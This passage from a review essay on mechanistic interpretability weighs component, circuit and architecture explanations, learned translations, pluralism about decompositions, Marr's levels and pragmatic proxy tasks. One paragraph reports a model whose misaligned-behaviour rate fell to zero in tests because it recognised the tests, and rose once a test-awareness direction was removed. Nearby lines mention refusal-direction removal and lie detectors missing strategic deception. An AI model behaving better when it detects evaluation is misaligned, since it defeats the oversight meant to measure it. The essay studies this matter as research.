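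The experiments went beyond the theorem by including models that could not do the task. The IOI algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as translations and tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. In the largest model, an eight-layer translation scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

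Not every algorithm fitted so easily in practice. On a version of the four-shape task, an algorithm that merely copied the first item scored about 50 per cent with every kind of translation. The researchers suspect that their translation network was too small.

One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score of a linear translation rose with the model's accuracy, as it should if the translation reveals something the model has learned. But the score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear translation may do some of the task itself. There is also evidence that models encode some features non-linearly, and Geiger and colleagues consider a general restriction to linear features too strict.

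Researchers could instead weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, classifiers trained to read information from activations, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

Testing on new inputs is more promising. The learned translation for IOI failed when the training and test sentences contained different names, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. But the learned translations worked on unseen inputs in the main experiments, so one successful test on new data is not enough. At a minimum, researchers should test the same kind of translation on an untrained copy of the model and on names absent from the training data.

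The problem hardly affects explanations in terms of whole heads, because the architecture fixes their boundaries and no learned translation is needed. It matters more for circuits whose variables are spread over many neurons. The match with untrained transformers probably comes from the translation, since a simple network without attention scored over 80 per cent on the four-part task with random weights. The match is therefore not evidence that the architecture contains the algorithm.

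### Four conditions, and whether the architecture meets them

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) propose four conditions that every explanation in the field must meet:

- **Model-level:** it explains the neural network, not a larger system that samples text from the network or gives it tools.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause but fails this condition.
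- **Causal-mechanistic:** it describes how each step produces the next. "Metals expand when heated" states a law, whereas an account of atoms that vibrate harder and move further apart describes a mechanism.
- **Falsifiable:** some possible observation would count against it.

They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the explanation and the model to give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires their intermediate states to match layer by layer.

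An account of one head usually explains one step in how the model produces its output. Copy suppression, for example, explains what head 10.7 does with a token that earlier layers predict, but not how those layers arrive at the prediction. A circuit comes closer to explaining every step, although attribution graphs leave out how attention patterns arise.

Architecture-level accounts meet the conditions to different degrees. The $\mathrm{TC}^0$ limit on a single pass is about the network itself, so it is model-level. The corresponding results for chain of thought describe a larger system that includes the loop feeding tokens back into the network, so they are not model-level. The limit also resembles an explanation by law. It follows from a fact about organisation, the fixed number of successive steps, but it does not trace causes and effects through any particular run. No experiment could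 refute the theorem, although one could show that a real model violates its assumptions.

Giunti and Garavaglia's dynamic parameters are real numbers inside the network, so they are ontic. But their general account leaves out the learned values, so it describes kinds of dependence rather than a complete causal chain. No output could count against their reconstruction, but they also claim that this kind of dependence makes models unusually sensitive to prompts, and that claim is falsifiable.

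The explanation of attention sinks is the strongest, because it traces a causal chain through the attention head and the experiment with sigmoid attention could have refuted it. But the chain depends on keys and values shaped by training, so the architecture is only part of the explanation.

I therefore consider the account of attention sinks a mechanistic explanation that cites a feature of the architecture, and the $\mathrm{TC}^0$ limit a valid explanation of a different kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not treat research outside their definition as useless.

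### How far a finding extends

The 2026 ICML paper *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* classifies explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. Component, circuit and architecture are positions on the first axis only, so two explanations with the same target can still differ on the other three.

Some researchers study induction by ablating parts of a trained model, and others by proving theorems. An explanation of how two heads complete a pattern covers a single run of the model, but an explanation of how those heads form covers thousands of training steps, so evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

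Researchers most easily claim too much when they say how far a finding generalises. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott argues that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. Until it has them, a claim should cover only what was tested. Extending it to new prompts, another training run, a larger model or a different model family requires new evidence each time.

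A proof has the widest scope because it covers every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has trained yet. Experiments on the architecture cover less. For example, Gu and colleagues' comparison of attention formulas directly covers only models of the sizes they trained.

The scope of a claim also determines what would refute it. Induction circuits in Mamba refute the claim that a language model needs attention heads to learn induction, but they do not affect the claim that transformers usually learn induction, or any claim about how GPT-2 Small does so.

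| Target | Question answered | Evidence needed | Permitted scope | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | What does this part contribute to the behaviour? | Interventions on the part, with checks for backups, and an account of what it reads and writes | The model and range of inputs tested | The behaviour is unchanged after removal of the part and its possible backups, or the part does something else within the stated range |
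| Circuit | How do these parts produce the behaviour together? | Tests of the circuit alone and of the model without it, plus interventions on intermediate steps, with controls on any learned translation | The model, task and kinds of prompt tested | An intervention on an intermediate step gives a result that the explanation rules out. If the circuit is supposed to be complete, the model can also refute the claim by doing the task without it |
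| Architecture | Why do models of this design share a property or limit? | A proof that holds for any weights, or matched models trained with and without the feature | For a proof, every model that meets its assumptions. For an experiment, designs and training conditions like those tested | A model meets the stated conditions but lacks the property, or removing the supposedly responsible feature makes no difference in matched models |

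## Is there one right target, or does it depend on the purpose?

Explanations of a component, a circuit and an architecture answer different questions about a network. Some researchers still hope that a trained network has one correct division into parts, which would settle what explanations should target. Others think the right target depends on what the explanation is for.

### Natural joints or nested levels

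*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the hope of finding one right target as carving neural networks "at their joints". The image comes from Plato, who compared good classification to cutting up an animal where its bones meet. On this view, the only problem with heads and neurons is that they divide the network in the wrong places. The view is attractive because, if the joints exist, researchers could find a model's units once and use them to explain everything it does.

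Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of the "One True Decomposition" and see no good reason to make it. In biology, mechanisms nest inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is one step in how a brain circuit works, but it also has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Neither level is more real or more mechanistic than the other. Which level of a neural network matters depends on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. This position is a form of explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models built for different aims.

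Feature splitting is a problem for realists because they expect the network to have a definite set of features, but the features found depend on the size of the dictionary. Pluralists can accept both a small dictionary and a large one, much as a zoologist can use both "dog" and "mammal".

The comparison with biology is weaker when two decompositions are at the same scale. Singular value decomposition and parameter decomposition both split weight matrices into rank-one pieces, but the pieces differ, and neither set describes the other in finer detail. The nested levels in biology therefore give no reason to think both sets are equally good.

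Realism would gain support if methods with different assumptions found the same units, and if those units worked for both predicting and editing a model. Finding several decompositions that remained equally faithful under every intervention tried would support pluralism. The evidence is mixed. Parameter decomposition found about the same number of units regardless of its capacity, which fits realism, but two runs found rather different units. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a similar result for sparse autoencoders, in which individual features changed between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. If networks have natural divisions, they may lie between groups of directions rather than between single directions.

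### Choosing a unit by its use

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare units by the goals they serve. A mediator, in their terms, is any internal part through which an input affects the output. They suggest different mediators for three goals:

| Goal | Suggested unit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour without a hypothesis about it | Fine-grained directions, such as sparse autoencoder features | Somebody has to label them, and they may not be faithful to the model |
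| Test a hypothesis about how the model does a task | Subspaces found by searching for the variables in the hypothesis | The researcher has to anticipate the mechanism |
| Find where in the model a behaviour depends on | Heads, neurons or whole layers | The location reveals little about how the model produces the behaviour |

The mechanism can be hard to anticipate. Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello first assumed that it tracked which squares held black and white pieces. Later work found that it tracked which pieces belonged to the player whose turn it was and which belonged to the opponent, so its representation of the board switched with every turn.

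*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared some of these units directly by testing how well each isolates a variable that a task requires. A supervised search that learns a rotation of the activations for that variable worked best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, although they should have if autoencoders had found the network's natural divisions. But researchers chose the variables, and a model may use different ones, as the Othello model did.

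In a later competition on the same benchmark, methods with non-linear components did substantially better (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). This result is hard to interpret, because a flexible enough non-linear translation can match an algorithm even to a model that cannot do the task.

### One trained model or networks in general

Researchers also disagree about whether to explain individual trained models or a whole class of them. On the question of whether language models understand anything, Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms a single model uses for a given task, rather than judging language models as a class. Because one model can use several kinds of mechanism, any judgment about the class would be wrong about many cases.

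Their example of grokking suggests that even a single model may be too broad a target. A network that groks memorises its training examples, seems to make no progress for a long time, and then abruptly starts to solve new ones. Its mechanism changes even though its architecture and data stay the same, so an explanation also has to specify the stage of training.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also conclude that researchers often have to study the trained model. They accept that the architecture sets some limits before any training, but they warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because a model is trained to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. The training objective shapes what a model does but doesn't fully describe it. Kästner and Crook think that studying parts separately fails to show how a trained system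 works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe.

On the other side, Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect there to be general mathematical laws of how networks learn (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026). They call this theory "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They argue for studying networks as a class because behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one system.

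Simon and colleagues cite two image generators, one convolutional and one a transformer, that produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also become more alike as the models improve, though they caution that this convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

If these results hold up, they weaken the case for targeting the transformer family as much as the case for targeting a single model. Attention cannot explain an outcome that a convolutional network also reaches. Simon and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from structure in the data, which would also fit the discovery of induction circuits in Mamba.

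The two sides mostly want to explain different things. Learning mechanics is about aggregate quantities, such as how prediction error falls as models grow. Simon and colleagues concede that it is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. For example, a law about average error would not show whether a particular model had memorised that Austin is the capital of Texas or worked it out in two steps.

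### Are small parts the wrong place to start?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think researchers should start from a model's high-level properties, and they reject explaining models from neurons and circuits upward. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. The two authors think language models are complex systems of the same kind, with huge numbers of weak, non-linear connections.

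They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind will leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that behaved the same way.

This argument is stronger against a short explanation of a whole model than against an explanation of one behaviour. For example, a circuit of 12 nodes explains how a small sparse model closes a quotation. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because even the circuit for choosing between two names matches GPT-2 Small only on average and fails on many individual sentences.

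Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs a single task. The parts they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Williams and colleagues dismiss the charge of reductionism in a footnote, arguing that mechanisms exist at every level and the lower ones are not more important. A mechanistic explanation can therefore be about large-scale patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour an alternative, representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Such a pattern could well be part of a mechanism, but to explain it researchers would also need to know what produces the pattern and what it affects.

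Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep much of their behaviour when whole layers are removed, and infer that how the parts are organised matters more than the parts themselves. This is a good reason to prefer circuits to components, but not to give up on mechanisms. The footnote doesn't address the complaint about the track record, though, since a mechanism may exist at every level and still take too much effort to find.

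### Judging methods by what they achieve

Some researchers now share that complaint. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that they had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now judge a method by its results on a "proxy task", a measurable problem that stands in for a larger goal.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent in tests, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

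This did not require anyone to know how the model recognises a test. But Nanda and colleagues admit that it is difficult to check whether such a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness or is a side effect of the intervention. The 8 per cent figure is informative only if the direction does what its label implies, so here the method's usefulness depends on a true claim about the model's internals.

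Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. If a model's refusals depend on one direction, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Nanda and colleagues count falsifiable predictions like this as proxy tasks, so their standard is close to the usual test of a mechanistic claim.

They also warn that a method may come to fit the proxy rather than the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, supports the general approach but objects that it has no account of how a researcher would notice that a proxy has stopped tracking its goal.

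In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding networks, citing progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including work on weight-sparse models. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. This part of the dispute is about how to spend research time, so finding out which parts of a network are real would not settle it.

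### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system can be understood at three levels. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to language models. Induction can illustrate all three:

| Level | Question | Answer for induction |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Predict the next token. In text that repeats itself, the token that came next last time is a good guess |
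| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Record which token precedes each position, find the record that matches the current token, and copy the token found there |
| Implementation | What carries out those steps? | The learned matrices of a previous-token head and an induction head |

Researchers disagree about where mechanistic interpretability belongs in this scheme. Ku and colleagues place circuits, including induction heads, at the implementation level, and *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also places the field there. Simon and colleagues put the field roughly at the algorithmic level and learning mechanics below it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sorts research on explaining AI across all three levels.

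The disagreement is understandable, because a good account of the induction circuit answers both the second and third questions. Marr's levels classify the questions we can ask about components, circuits and architectures, not those objects themselves. No single level corresponds to the architecture, which supplies much of the implementation and also limits which algorithms a single layer can run. Marr's scheme therefore supports the pluralist's claim that one system needs several kinds of explanation, but it can't show which way of dividing a weight matrix is correct.

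### Editing, predicting and designing

If the purpose determines the target, then each practical task should point to one. Three common tasks do so only in part.

To edit one behaviour, researchers usually need a component small enough to change without disturbing much else. Mueller and colleagues cite a comparison in which ablating sparse features was significantly more effective than ablating neurons. Researchers also relied on a single small piece of the weights when they manually edited an emoticon in a parameter decomposition.

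But finding the part responsible for a behaviour doesn't guarantee a good edit. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the places where causal tests locate a behaviour are not the best places to edit it. Strong edits can also affect unrelated behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature clearly had a causal role, but such a large change also affected conversations unrelated to bridges.

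Researchers can sometimes predict a model's behaviour on new inputs without knowing anything about its internals. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that language models would do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where this should make no difference. They asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. According to Ku and colleagues, its accuracy was 97 per cent when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. On a simple cipher, it decoded 51 per cent of likely sentences and 13 per cent of unlikely word sequences.

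The training objective predicts a tendency across many models and tasks, while the circuit for closing nested lists predicted a specific error, one missing bracket after a very long list. Someone could start with the objective to learn which tasks are risky, or with the circuit to learn how a model will fail at one task. Both uses involve prediction, so prediction is too broad a purpose to determine which target to choose.

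For designing the next model, explanations of a class are the most useful, since the new model has no heads or circuits to study yet. Simon and colleagues give the example of the learning rate $\eta$, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. The theory they describe splits it into two factors:

$$\eta=\eta_0\,n^{c}$$

Here $n$ is the network's width, and the exponent $c$ comes from analysing the limit of infinite width. Most choices of exponents either keep the network's features from changing during training or make training fail. With the choice that lets features develop, the best $\eta_0$ stays nearly constant as the width changes, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it for a large one. Because the analysis describes infinitely wide networks, it does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

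Gated attention, another improvement at this level, came with an explanation of how it affects attention sinks. Research on circuits has also contributed to design. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, a family of designs that process text without standard attention.

### Can a pluralist call an explanation wrong?

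Pluralism would be empty if researchers could rescue any failed explanation by naming another purpose for it. Hu and colleagues avoid this by treating the choice of what to explain as a hypothesis and testing it with evidence from neighbouring levels. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to a variable would then check whether the wider population still carries the same information without that neuron. In the prefrontal cortex, the information remained after researchers excluded the individually selective neurons, so an account based only on those neurons would have missed much of how the brain represents the task.

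They describe a study of mice that tested rival explanations at the same level. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. This activity might depend on each half separately, on two redundant copies, or on an interaction between the halves. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The results ruled out a purely local mechanism and supported the view that the halves are partly redundant and can each restore the other. Pluralists have no reason to resist this conclusion, because the rival explanations all addressed the same question.

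In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare explanations that use different parts. They score each explanation for faithfulness to the model and for complexity, then look for the best combination. Researchers could then reject an explanation that was both less faithful and more complicated than a rival. They would still have to decide how much error the purpose allows before choosing between a simple explanation with some errors and a complicated one with fewer.

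An explanation can be unhelpful for a particular purpose without being false. Dividing GPT-2 Small into four groups of three layers doesn't explain how it chooses "Mary" over "John", but an engineer who has to spread the model over four chips may need that division. An explanation that predicts the wrong result of an intervention, however, is false whatever the purpose. In the XOR network, for example, an account that mentions only the difference route wrongly predicts the network's answer for some inputs, so it is false as a complete explanation.

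Many claims about components fall between these cases because nobody has said which text they cover. "Head 10.7 works against the right answer" is true on the name task but false on ordinary text. A pluralist can judge the claim true or false once someone specifies which text it is about.
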